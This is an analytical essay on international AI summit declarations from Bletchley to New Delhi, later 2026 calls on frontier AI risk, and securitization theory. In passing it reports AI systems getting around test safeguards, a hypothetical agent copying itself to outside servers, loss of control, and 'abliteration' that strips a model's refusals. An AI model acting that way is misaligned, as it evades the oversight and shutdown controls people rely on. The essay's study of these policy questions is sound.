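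The United States, the United Kingdom and China all endorsed it, which had not happened since Bletchley. Russia and Ukraine also endorsed it, as did Iran and Israel. These countries were unlikely to all accept a text that required much of any of them.

The declaration has seven pillars, which the Indian hosts called chakras. Under each, the governments set out an aim and then recognized or took note of something that supports it.

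| Pillar | Aim | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | Affordable access to AI and the internet | A charter on spreading AI more widely |
| Economic growth and social good | Wider adoption | A collection of successful uses for others to copy |
| Secure and trusted AI | Robust systems that people trust | A shared platform of tools, benchmarks and good practice |
| Science | Better research infrastructure | A network of scientific institutions |
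| Access for social empowerment | Access to knowledge and services | A platform for exchanging experience |
| Human capital | Skills and training | Principles on retraining and a guide to workforce development |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | AI that uses less energy | Principles on efficient AI and a guide to infrastructure |

Every pillar includes something "voluntary", and the word occurs ten times in a text of about two pages. A health ministry that wanted an AI system for reading X-rays could find one from another country in the collection of successful uses and adapt it. That might be very useful, but no government has to contribute an example or use one.

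In New Delhi, the governments gave danger half a sentence, noting that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". This wording, which refers only to "potential" security aspects, is weaker than at Bletchley, where they called it "especially urgent" to understand the risks of frontier AI.

The meaning of "security aspects" is also unclear. The phrase could cover a terrorist who uses a model to design a virus, but it could just as easily mean a hospital chatbot that leaks patients' records. The governments also recognize "the importance of security in AI systems", which sounds closer to the chatbot example. The remedies they mention are voluntary measures led by industry, technical solutions, and "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation".

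The New Delhi declaration does not contain the words "risk", "harm" or "safety", and it does not mention any earlier summit. The Paris signatories had mentioned one risk and praised the first two summits.

As in Paris, the hosts and their guests had settled the wording on danger beforehand. A revised draft dated 10 February, circulated to European governments in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), already contains the final passage on security word for word. An earlier version must have existed and might show whether anyone had asked for the declaration to say more about danger.

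At the summit itself, Yoshua Bengio presented the second International AI Safety Report, and Brookings describes several panels on testing AI systems. Participants discussed how hard it had become to measure new abilities, because the best models were becoming too capable for the existing tests. As in Paris, the people most interested in the dangers talked about them at the summit, but governments left them out of the text.

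### How the United States could sign

Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States then endorsed a global declaration on AI. These positions are compatible if "governance" means binding rules or bodies that supervise governments, because the declaration creates neither. Brookings reads the endorsement as a sign that Washington might accept voluntary cooperation while opposing binding rules and new international bodies.

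The wording of the New Delhi text also made it easier to sign. Reports from Paris had blamed the American refusal on the terms "inclusive" and "sustainable" and on references to multilateralism, the environment and the United Nations. The New Delhi text contains neither adjective and does not mention the United Nations. It has a section on energy, but presents efficiency partly as a way to make AI cheaper. The governments promise to respect "national sovereignty", a phrase that suited Washington as well as Beijing and New Delhi.

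Sovereignty also helped Kratsios promote American exports. Many countries at the summit wanted "AI sovereignty", meaning less dependence on foreign technology, and he offered them American technology as the way to get it. According to Brookings, his government was promoting an export programme under which a partner country could build its own AI services on American chips, cloud computing and models while keeping sensitive data at home. Several American agencies would help with finance, and a new Tech Corps would send people abroad to help install the systems. A declaration urging every country to adopt AI helped promote this programme.

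A country that builds its public services on American chips has only a limited kind of sovereignty, because it still depends on the United States to supply them. Researchers at Brookings think most countries cannot become fully independent anyway and recommend managing the dependence, for example by using several suppliers.

The British endorsement is harder to explain. In February 2025 the government refused to sign the Paris statement, partly because it did not sufficiently address the "harder questions around national security". The New Delhi declaration addressed them even less, yet Britain endorsed it, which makes the official explanation for the Paris refusal less convincing. The obvious difference is that the United States signed the second time, but ministers may also have come to expect less of the summits or been reluctant to offend India.

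### What the companies promised in New Delhi

In Seoul, companies had made promises about severe risks, but neither of their commitments in New Delhi was about those risks. One was to share anonymized information on how people use AI, so that governments could study its effects on jobs and skills. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* describes the other, which was to test whether AI systems work well "across languages, cultures, and real-world use cases". Companies and governments would develop datasets and benchmarks for languages that existing tests neglect, and each could choose its own tools and methods.

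This responds to a real problem. A model that gives sound medical advice in English may give worse advice in Tamil, and a developer that tests only in English will not find out. The same tests could also help with severe risks, since a model might refuse a request for help with a nerve agent in English but grant it in another language. However, the stated purpose was to improve the service for diverse populations. The companies did not add to the promises they had made in Seoul, and the summit did not hold them to account for those promises.

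### What survived from Bletchley and Seoul

The most lasting result of the early summits has been the network of AI safety institutes that leaders announced in Seoul. Its members have since renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from the name as the British and American institutes did from theirs. Brookings reports that the renamed American centre still convenes the network.

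The members have also tested models together. In their first exercise, in 2024, testers from several countries examined the same Meta model, partly to see whether they would reach the same results. The third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, and covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber-attacks.

International agreement on risk would depend on such exercises. If Britain and Japan agreed that no company may release a model that can break into a power company's network on its own, they would also need a common way to test for that ability. Otherwise, British testers might give a model more time or better tools than Japanese testers did, and find that it crossed the limit when the Japanese testers found that it did not.

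One piece of safety work even started at the Paris summit, where the OECD introduced a system for companies to report on how they follow the Hiroshima process, a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 drew up in 2023. Brookings says that a second version of the reporting system is in preparation. None of this work required a summit declaration to mention catastrophe. It continued because it had staff, budgets and partners abroad, which the plan for risk thresholds never had.

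Switzerland will host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, and can choose a different agenda.

### The warnings of autumn 2026

Outside the summit series, warnings about severe risks multiplied within a few weeks.

| Date in 2026 | Event | New commitments |
|---|---|---|
| 17 September | King Charles meets AI executives in Scotland | None in public |
| 21 September | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Proposals only |
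| 23 September | Company heads ask the United Nations to control AI | None |
| 9 November | Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | Voluntary promises by governments and companies |
| November | Essay in *Qiushi*, a Chinese Communist Party journal | None |
| 23 November | António Guterres asks for a global framework | Proposal only |
| 30 November | The British prime minister announces plans for the G20 | An aim for November 2027 |
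| 4 December | Dumfries House Principles | Ten principles, with no known means of enforcement |

King Charles III invited about 30 executives, policymakers and researchers to Dumfries House, a country house in Scotland. Nvidia, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic sent representatives. He told them that people were anxious for reassurance that "we will not lose control of our destiny, or our souls". *We will not lose control of our destiny* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also said AI's own creators were increasingly warning that it might develop "darker capacities", perhaps even to take life. The King has no power to regulate anybody, and the executives made no public commitments that day.

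Four days later the Finnish president's office published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which warns of "serious risks to safety and security" from the rapid development of frontier models. The warning starts from recent cases in which AI systems got around the safeguards on their tests and exploited vulnerabilities, whereas the warnings of 2023 had relied mainly on what future models might do.

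More than 20 leaders, including some from Finland and Norway, supported the call. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), they wanted mandatory safety testing, shared incident reporting and possibly an institution backed by the United Nations. These measures went well beyond anything in the Bletchley Declaration, but the leaders had not yet adopted them.

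On 23 September, the day the United Nations Security Council met to discuss AI, the heads of major AI companies asked the United Nations to regulate the technology they were building. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole" if people managed it poorly, according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). As in 2023, some of the most prominent warnings came from people who were selling the technology. Their requests were more specific than the one-sentence statement on extinction they had signed then, but regulation from the United Nations is likely to take a long time.

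### Macron's second Paris text

President Macron changed his emphasis more than any other summit host. In February 2025 he promoted adoption and investment. On 14 October 2026 he devoted an entire meeting of France's defence council to AI. In *Emmanuel Macron place l'IA au rang du nucléaire et de l'espace*, Loupia (2026) took this as a sign that he ranked AI with nuclear weapons and space. Loupia also noted that French companies' cybersecurity duties still depended on a law that the National Assembly had not debated in full session, nearly two years after the European Union's deadline.

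On 9 November Macron held a meeting at the Élysée Palace with about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them joining by video. He said that AI posed "real risks to our collective security". The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, published in full in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). In it, governments and companies say they will focus on misuse, including cyber-attacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and on the risks of "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". The Paris statement of 2025 had mentioned none of these.

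The signatories credit several earlier efforts, including the Hiroshima process, the companies' Seoul commitments and the Finnish call, as well as a G7 meeting on AI at Evian. They do not mention the 2025 Paris statement or the New Delhi declaration.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch government's list, published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, probably because the text was still open to new endorsements. Companies on both lists include Anthropic, Cohere, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Mistral had missed the Seoul deadline for publishing a safety framework, so its signature was a small advance.

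*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the call. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, still took part in the discussions. Neither list includes South Korea or India, which hosted the second and fourth summits, or Switzerland, which will host the next.

The signatories made three main promises. They would build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format. Developers would follow the safety standards of the relevant national authorities and tell the public about their models' capabilities and risks. Governments and companies would share warnings about serious incidents, and governments would give whistleblowers a confidential way to raise concerns.

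The most concrete promise is that developers will have a way to stop "model operations within their control", including during training and internal use. If a company's AI agent starts copying itself to servers elsewhere, the company should be able to stop the agent on its own machines. But it may have no control over the copies that have already left, and these would worry people most. The promise also does not cover models that the public has downloaded, because their developers cannot switch them off. The signatories do acknowledge a related danger, "abliteration", which means altering a model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests.

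Other promises are easier to get around. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices". A company that already lets outsiders test its models can carry on as before, and perhaps other companies can too. The promise of "strict compliance" with national standards requires little in countries that have no such standards.

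There is also some evidence of late changes. In the Canadian copy, the signatories say results are urgently needed in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which appeared later that evening, adds "verification". This is useful because outsiders need a way to check whether a company has kept its word, but the commitments that follow do not specify who would check.

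CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Paris Call was too weak. Stanciuc noted that it sets no shared limits on risk. More than two years after ministers in Seoul planned to develop proposals for such limits, a smaller group of governments returned to the subject without setting any. The Paris Call is more detailed than the Seoul texts on incidents and shutdown but less ambitious in defining unacceptable risk.

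### China and the United States

The two countries with the most advanced AI industries stayed out of the Paris Call, but people in both were discussing severe risks. In November *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal, published the essay "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?", which argued that frontier models were already showing signs of escaping human constraints. The essay also raised the possibility that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, could threaten humanity's survival.

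China had endorsed the word "catastrophic" at Bletchley, but the *Qiushi* essay was about human survival, a subject the Bletchley Declaration avoided. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, knew of no stronger language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay suggests that party officials found the subject acceptable, though it does not commit the Chinese government to anything. It also weakens the 2023 suspicion that China discussed these risks only to please foreigners, because *Qiushi* is written mainly for party members.

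The American government preferred to deal with its companies directly. In September it reached the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, an agreement with major AI developers. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that a White House task force has since set deadlines for parts of it. Developers are to set up internal safety teams and arrange outside evaluations of their models by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they should also have internal controls and independent committees to review their compliance.

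In Paris, JD Vance had mocked "hand-wringing about safety", but by the end of 2026 the same administration was setting companies deadlines for creating safety teams. These deadlines are more precise than anything in the Paris Call, although LaCasse adds that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses one. The administration was no more willing to accept international rules than before, but it had adopted some of the substance of the safety agenda as domestic policy, where it could choose the terms.

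### Plans for a wider agreement

On 23 November, Al Jazeera reported, United Nations secretary-general António Guterres called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing the risks of AI, with independent oversight. Kratsios had rejected such oversight in New Delhi, and Guterres could not commit any government to it.

A week later Andy Burnham, by then the British prime minister, told a parliamentary committee that AI had reached a "tipping point" and might escape human control, "with potentially significant consequences for harm". According to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), he hoped to negotiate a global agreement on AI during Britain's year as president of the G20, a group of major economies, and have leaders ratify it on a similar timescale, at their summit in Manchester in November 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's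 *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) records that earlier that month he had promised to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda and offered other countries the expertise of the AI Security Institute.

Burnham's language was close to Rishi Sunak's in 2023, but he chose a different forum, the G20. Its membership is fixed, so a host cannot get agreement by inviting only those who already agree. Britain would need both the United States and China, as members, to accept any agreement that the whole group was to ratify.

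On 4 December the King's initiative produced its own text. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that had also held a discussion with Chinese participants before Bletchley, had continued the talks in private since September. Its *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) describes principles that call for "prudence at the frontier", human accountability, and fair sharing of AI's benefits and burdens. Under the principles, developers must also address "potential existential risks", according to ABC News, and humans must always remain in control because the "stakes are ultimate".

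Governments had kept the word "existential" out of the Bletchley Declaration. Three years later it appeared in a set of principles that LaCasse says Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had signed. Google's signature shows that it did not stay out of the Paris Call because it refused to discuss such risks at all. But the principles were easier to accept than a regulation would have been. The Ditchley Foundation says they are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system, and LaCasse found it unclear whether they bind the companies in any way.

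## Was the change a desecuritization?

An issue can be desecuritized only if someone has first securitized it. A government that stops discussing potholes has not desecuritized them, because they were never treated as a security issue. In *Reconstructing desecuritisation*, Lene Hansen warns that the concept would lose its point if scholars applied it to everything outside security, since most issues have never come close to being securitized.

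An issue that is no longer treated as a security matter can move into ordinary politics, where governments argue about it, make decisions and spend money on it. It can also drop out of politics altogether, so that the state ignores it and nobody debates it in public. Hansen suggests keeping the word "desecuritization" for a move into ordinary politics.

By these standards, the change between Bletchley and Paris was mostly not a desecuritization. The governments at Bletchley never quite securitized AI, and in Paris they did not move its worst dangers into ordinary politics. The theory still helps describe what changed, which differed between the summit texts and American policy.

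### Had governments securitized AI at Bletchley?

The theory has tests for the threat, the referent object (whatever needs protecting), the extraordinary measures and the audience. The Bletchley Declaration comes closest to meeting the test for the threat, since "serious, even catastrophic, harm" is grave language for a diplomatic text. But the theory requires a threat to survival, and the signatories described only a "potential" for harm. The text published by the UK Government does not contain the word "threat", and "security" occurs only in "cybersecurity" and "food security". This does not settle the matter, because a speaker can make a security claim without using the word. Rishi Sunak came much closer to a securitizing move a week before the Declaration, when he read out the Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction.

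The referent object is hard to identify. The signatories wanted AI to be safe "for the good of all" and called many of its risks "inherently international", but they did not specify who or what would suffer the catastrophe. The Declaration never uses the word "humanity". Many readers probably assumed that humanity was meant, but a government worried only about its own hospitals and banks could have signed the same text.

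Bletchley clearly fails the test of extraordinary measures. *Taking control* (2023), a set of policy proposals on extinction risk from the month before the summit, shows what might have passed. For an "adequate" result, governments would have had to acknowledge that continued frontier development posed an extinction risk. They would also have had to agree in principle to limit the training of ever larger models and to require proof of safety before anyone developed very advanced ones. An "insufficient" result was an endorsement of voluntary measures that did not address extinction. The Bletchley signatories promised research, testing and cooperation, so their agreement is closest to "insufficient".

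The agreement on testing models, which the UK Government published on the second day, was the closest thing to a security measure, since it included only allies and selected companies. But regulators routinely examine medicines and aircraft before anyone may sell them. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, make the same comparison for the reporting duties in President Biden's executive order, which they think fit easily within normal politics. They believe governments would probably have to securitize AI before they could register, monitor and control every system above a certain level of capability, and nobody at Bletchley agreed to anything like that.

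The audience, 28 countries and the European Union, accepted that the harm could be catastrophic, and Castro complained at the time that they had legitimized a belief in existential risk. They therefore accepted the claim about danger, but in securitization theory an audience also accepts a departure from the normal rules. The Security Council voted on an exceptional response to Ebola in 2014, whereas the Bletchley text contained no comparable measure for governments to accept or refuse.

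Lo used a looser test for Chinese documents on HIV/AIDS, in which a call for urgent new measures was enough to count as securitization. The Bletchley Declaration might pass that test, because its signatories wanted urgent study of the risks. But the Paris statement might pass too, because its signatories stressed the "need and urgency" of narrowing inequalities, according to the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada. A test that treats narrowing inequalities as a security matter is too loose to show a change between the two summits.

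### Did Paris return AI to ordinary politics?

If Bletchley did securitize AI, at least for the leaders who talked about extinction, then Paris looks rather like what Ole Wæver, who developed the concept of desecuritization, wanted for East and West in the late 1980s. He hoped that more of their dealings would become purely "economic", "social" and "political". The Paris agenda of jobs, energy and competition fits that description.

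Leaders cannot desecuritize AI by announcing that it is no longer a threat, because they would still be discussing it as a possible threat. The evidence for a desecuritization is therefore mostly silence and changes of subject, and both were common in Paris. Hansen distinguishes four forms that desecuritization can take, though real cases may combine them.

In change through stabilization, rivals stop treating an issue as a security matter although their larger conflict remains. Hansen's model is détente, the easing of tension during the Cold War, when each side had to accept the other as legitimate and reassure it. Paris does not fit this model, since JD Vance warned other countries there against working with authoritarian regimes. Bletchley was closer to détente, since the United States and China discussed a shared problem there during a dispute over chips.

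Rearticulation removes an issue from security by offering a political solution to the underlying danger or grievance. Denmark and Germany fought over their border in the nineteenth century. A referendum in 1920, followed by policies for the minorities on each side, made the border an ordinary political matter and eventually hardly a political matter at all. The equivalent for AI might be an agreed limit on dangerous capabilities, with a reliable way to enforce it. The Paris signatories offered nothing of this kind. The European Union's AI Act comes closer, because it deals with severe risks from the most powerful models through ordinary law, but the EU adopted it before the summit.

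Replacement means that one issue stops being treated as a security problem while another starts to be. One study Hansen cites found that Turkey stopped treating its relations with Syria and Iran as security problems while it began to treat northern Iraq as one. Some theorists think this is unavoidable, because a political community needs an enemy to define itself. The Paris statement introduces no new enemy, so replacement does not describe what its signatories did, though it fits the American vice-president's speech much better.

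The closest match is silencing, in which an issue disappears from security discussions and people who may be in danger lose attention and help. Hansen's example is Sierra Leone after its civil war, where aid organisations and their local partners described women who had been soldiers as victims or camp followers. Officials feared that male ex-combatants might start fighting again, so the men received money and programmes to help them return to civilian life, while the women were left out.

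Several people who wrote about the Paris summit described AI risk being sidelined. Transformer complained that the International AI Safety Report ended up in a back room while company executives took the main stage. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh writes in his commentary for RUSI that discussions of risk were "not so much deprioritised as excised", and recalls that organisations used hotels around the city for hastily arranged presentations on new security threats.

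Yet the people who feared a catastrophe were not silenced as the women in Sierra Leone were. They included famous scientists and the heads of wealthy companies, and newspapers printed their complaints within days. Hansen also thinks that silencing fits the theory less well than any other form of desecuritization, because the issue may never enter ordinary politics.

Officials may also be silent about a threat at a summit because their security policy on it has become so routine that they no longer need to justify it aloud. Leaders also sometimes soften their language without changing what their agencies do. For example, the American AI Safety Institute still had orders to test models for dangerous capabilities after the government dropped "safety" from its name.

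### A threat to humanity that governments never fully accepted

Alternatively, the attempt to securitize AI on behalf of all humanity may have failed before the Paris summit, leaving nothing to undo there. Nathan Sears, a political scientist who died before the Bletchley summit, had studied why such attempts usually fail. In his dissertation abstract, reproduced on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987–2023)*, he calls this "macrosecuritization failure" and finds that it depends mainly on whether the great powers agree or compete.

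Sears compared ten cases, including atomic energy, biological weapons, the ozone layer, climate change and AI. He thought two ideas of security competed in each. Leaders who want to protect humanity have reason to accept limits on what their own countries do, while leaders who want to protect the nation look to military strength and deterrence. After the Second World War, for example, scientists warned that atomic weapons endangered everyone and proposed international control. The plan failed because the United States and the Soviet Union each came to see falling behind the other as the greater danger.

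Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells add a possible reason from the work of Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver. A nation usually has a definite rival, which strengthens its members' sense of belonging. Humanity has no such rival, so leaders find it harder to rally people in its defence.

Much of what happened at Bletchley fits this account. The United States and China both accepted the warning of catastrophe, but their dispute over chips continued, and neither gave up anything important to reduce the danger.

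Rivalry does not explain the timing, however. The United States and China were already rivals when they signed the Declaration in 2023. France, which changed the agenda, mostly wanted investment, data centres and a larger AI industry, which are economic goals rather than matters of national survival. Sears's argument helps explain why the great powers did not limit frontier development, but it does less to explain why governments stopped mentioning the danger, since mentioning it had almost no downside for them.

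Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, find the existing explanations unconvincing for nuclear weapons and climate change. They look instead at how people think about time, since calling a danger existential suggests that humanity's time may run out. This could matter for AI, because the Bletchley signatories gave no date by which a catastrophe might happen. After fifteen months without one, officials could easily put the subject off, whether or not the United States and China were on good terms.

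### Was it risk management all along?

Olaf Corry's idea of riskification makes the change look smaller. Corry explains that some scholars had come to treat risk as simply the new form of security, one that extends exceptional measures to hypothetical dangers and makes those measures permanent. He wanted to keep risk and security separate. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells use a later version of his distinction between threats and risks that also includes ordinary politics. The examples in the last row are only illustrations.

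| | Threat | Risk | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What speakers describe | Direct harm to something valued | Conditions that could lead to harm | Something that people can measure and adjust |
| What they propose | Defence against an outside danger | Better management and more resilience | Trade-offs with other goals |
| What this justifies | Exceptional measures, such as secrecy | Precautions, such as safety margins | Compromise |
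| Example for AI | Seizing a data centre | Testing a model before release | Weighing new jobs against energy use |

The Bletchley Declaration belongs mostly in the middle column. Its signatories worried about capabilities that were "not fully understood", a condition that could lead to harm rather than an approaching enemy. They wanted better evidence, "risk-based policies" and tools for testing. At Seoul, ministers went further in the same direction by planning thresholds for severe risks, since a threshold is a kind of safety margin.

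Leaders have combined frightening language with mild measures before. *Politics for the day after tomorrow*, an article about climate change, observes that talk of an apocalypse rarely leads to emergency measures and more often leads to piecemeal, technocratic ones. It argues that this happens because climate politics combines the logic of security with the logic of risk. Fear gets leaders' attention, and officials then respond with a programme they can manage. The British response to the warnings of 2023 followed much the same pattern.

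If Bletchley was already about managing risks, Paris may only have changed the list of risks. The Paris signatories still wanted to address disinformation, and the observatories they supported would collect data on energy and jobs. Collecting such data is a normal first step in managing a slow-moving problem.

But managing a risk means continuing to watch it and take precautions, and the Paris signatories planned to do neither for biological weapons or loss of control. They let the work on thresholds lapse without replacing it. Most of their six priorities, such as wider access and economic growth, were about sharing the benefits of AI and belong to ordinary politics. The texts moved from managing severe risks towards bargaining over other subjects. This changed the kind of politics, though less than a move out of an emergency would have.

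### From protecting humanity to protecting the nation

A speaker can also play down one threat while building up another. Jonathan Luke Austin and Philippe Beaulieu-Brossard argued in 2018 that securitization and desecuritization can happen at the same time. After a terrorist attack, for example, a president might say that a religion is peaceful but that extremists acting in its name threaten the nation.

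Vance did something like this in Paris when he set AI safety aside and then warned of foreign adversaries. The warning, transcribed by Grabien, has most of the elements of a securitizing move: a speaker with authority, an enemy, a nation and its technology to protect, and a promise to block the threat. The Bletchley Declaration identifies no enemy and no clear object to protect, and it contains no promise to stop anyone.

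Vance also treated the American lead in AI as worth protecting in itself. He called the United States "the leader in AI" and said his administration planned "to keep it that way" (quoted in Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup*). Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, distinguishes AI systems built as commercial products from those that states build for defence and intelligence. Vance talked about American AI as a commercial product when he discussed European regulation and as a strategic asset when he discussed foreign adversaries.

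It is less clear whether his audience accepted the claim. The foreign leaders in the hall had no vote on it, and China signed the summit statement that the United States refused to sign. The administration had also inherited its most important measure, the chip restrictions, from Biden, so he needed less support from his audience than if he had been seeking new powers.

The idea that AI threatened the nation was not new either. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells counted 696 references to China in a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress. In 2024 another commission advised Congress to develop artificial general intelligence through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. This programme, intended to build the technology faster, would have been a far more extraordinary measure than anything governments agreed at Bletchley.

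American officials had therefore been talking about protecting the nation for years before the summits, and they continued to while Biden's government also discussed a danger to humanity. The summits dealt only with civilian uses of AI, which kept much of the argument about protecting the nation out of their texts. Vance continued that argument in Paris and dropped the concern for humanity. This explains the American position well, but not why dozens of other countries signed a text with neither concern in it.

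A policy meant to protect one nation can also protect others, depending on which danger the government has in mind and what it does about it. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a government that makes its AI companies protect their models from Chinese theft. The same security would make it harder for terrorists to get the models. They also point out that states gave up their biological weapons programmes for reasons of national security before they negotiated a treaty. But if one country seemed close to building an AI system that would give it a decisive advantage, its rivals might attack its data centres first.

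This makes them more hopeful than Sears about national security policies. The White House's July 2025 plan to screen orders of synthetic DNA gives their view some support. The White House wanted to protect Americans, but preventing people from building a dangerous virus also protects people in other countries.

### What studies of official language have found

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells based their argument on 25 American texts and statements from government bodies, scientists and other experts, and the press. They marked passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation", and counted how often the codes appeared separately and together. They treated references to an enemy and urgent calls for action as signs of threat language. Signs of risk language included discussion of underlying causes and ordinary regulation.

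The researchers recorded "risk" 1,135 times and "threat" 383 times. Regulation appeared together with risk 66 times but with threat only seven times. The balance between regulation and militarization varied a great deal between documents. In Biden's executive order of 2023, about 20 per cent of the codes concerned regulation and fewer than 2 per cent militarization. In the National Security Commission's 2019 report, the figures were about 3 and 11 per cent. The researchers think that institutions describe AI in ways that suit their own work, so a body set up to study national security will tend to look for enemies. That is plausible, but the documents were also four years apart, and the release of ChatGPT in between may explain some of the difference.

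Most of the scientists and technical organisations wanted to protect humanity. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify the Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction as threat language on a global scale. They classify three statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists, as global risk language because the statements called for research and international governance but not emergency powers. An American State Department text from September 2024, five months before Paris, contained neither kind of language, so the Biden administration could evidently discuss AI without talking about danger.

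The study cannot show whether American language changed after Paris, because the researchers submitted it in November 2024. They noticed that threat language was more common in documents from Donald Trump's first term and risk language in those from Biden's, but they had too few texts to be sure. They also chose the texts themselves, and a long report can contribute far more to the totals than a one-sentence statement.

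Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, applied a more automated method to official texts from the European Union, the United States and China from 2023 to 2025. For each of the three, they built a network linking words that tended to appear within 15 words of each other. They measured which words had the most links and which were linked to other well-connected words. They also scored how closely other words were associated with "safety", where 0 means that a word appears with "safety" only as often as chance would predict and 1 means that the two always appear together.

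| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word with the most links | "high risk" | "risk" | *anquan*, which means both safety and security |
| Words linked to other well-connected words | Conformity assessment, notified body | Education, employment, finance | Generated content, labelling |
| Word most closely associated with "safety" | Health (0.52) | Robustness (0.38) | Stability (0.24) |

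Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments regulate different things under the same name. In their account, the European Union certifies a product, the United States tries to make a system reliable, and China supervises a service that might disturb social order. They call this "structural incommensurability" and think it would make coordination very difficult even if all three wanted it.

Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Only 15 stretches of the American texts contained "robustness". Each stretch was 15 words long and overlapped the next, so a single use of the word could have produced all 15. The European link between safety and health rests on much more text, but it may arise partly because the AI Act often lists health, safety and fundamental rights together.

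Guo and Zhang also assume that all three governments have securitized AI, although certificates, labels and official filings look much like ordinary regulation. Their findings could still help explain why Bletchley led to so little, since governments that understood "safety" differently could sign the same declaration while fearing different things. But the signatories also named biotechnology and cybersecurity as areas of concern, and an engineered virus would be much the same danger in Brussels, Washington and Beijing.

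### Is it better to keep AI out of security politics?

Wæver generally preferred to keep issues out of security, but Hansen quotes his view that in some sufficiently worrying situations, "responsibility will entail securitisation in order to block the worst". He did not think a general rule could identify these situations in advance. Someone who expects people to lose control of AI within a few years could therefore accept his general preference and still want emergency measures, which someone who finds that scenario implausible would see as an abuse of power.

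Hobson and Corry warn that protecting humanity could become the work of "a global security elite" that serves the already dominant countries. They also criticise an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that they think leads to global surveillance and policing before anyone has committed a crime. For AI, an agency might need the right to inspect every large data centre. The countries with the most advanced chips and the best experts would probably run the agency, and other countries would have to trust them.

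That danger was still remote at Bletchley, because governments created no emergency powers. Hobson and Corry's concern applies better to proposals for strict international control than to the Declaration. It is also somewhat relevant to the testing agreement, in which a small group of mostly rich countries and their companies began to decide how to test a technology that everyone would have to live with.

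Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells would prefer governments to manage AI risks through ordinary policy in the long run. They acknowledge that this also has drawbacks. If officials constantly warn about risks, people may feel permanently insecure and accept more monitoring of their lives.

Others think that an issue can be neglected once it is no longer treated as a security matter. Hansen cites a study of George W. Bush's administration, which stopped treating environmental problems in defence as security issues and also took them out of political debate. Writing about nuclear weapons in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, Lewis-Jones (2025) argues that failing to put humanity's survival first would be catastrophic and would defeat the main purpose of national security, which is survival.

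Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks the most advanced AI systems need an international process that is separate from the wider summits and closely involves security experts. He believes the United States would accept this more easily than broad regulation, because it would cover only a few models and developers. A separate process would also make it harder for a host to drop severe risks in favour of other subjects. But it would give a small group of experts and officials considerable influence, which is close to what Hobson and Corry fear.

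MacCarthy welcomed the change in Paris and does not regard it as neglect. But the signatories also left out dangers he took seriously, such as biological weapons, without moving them into ordinary politics. People who share Wæver's preference for ordinary politics can therefore still object to what happened in Paris.
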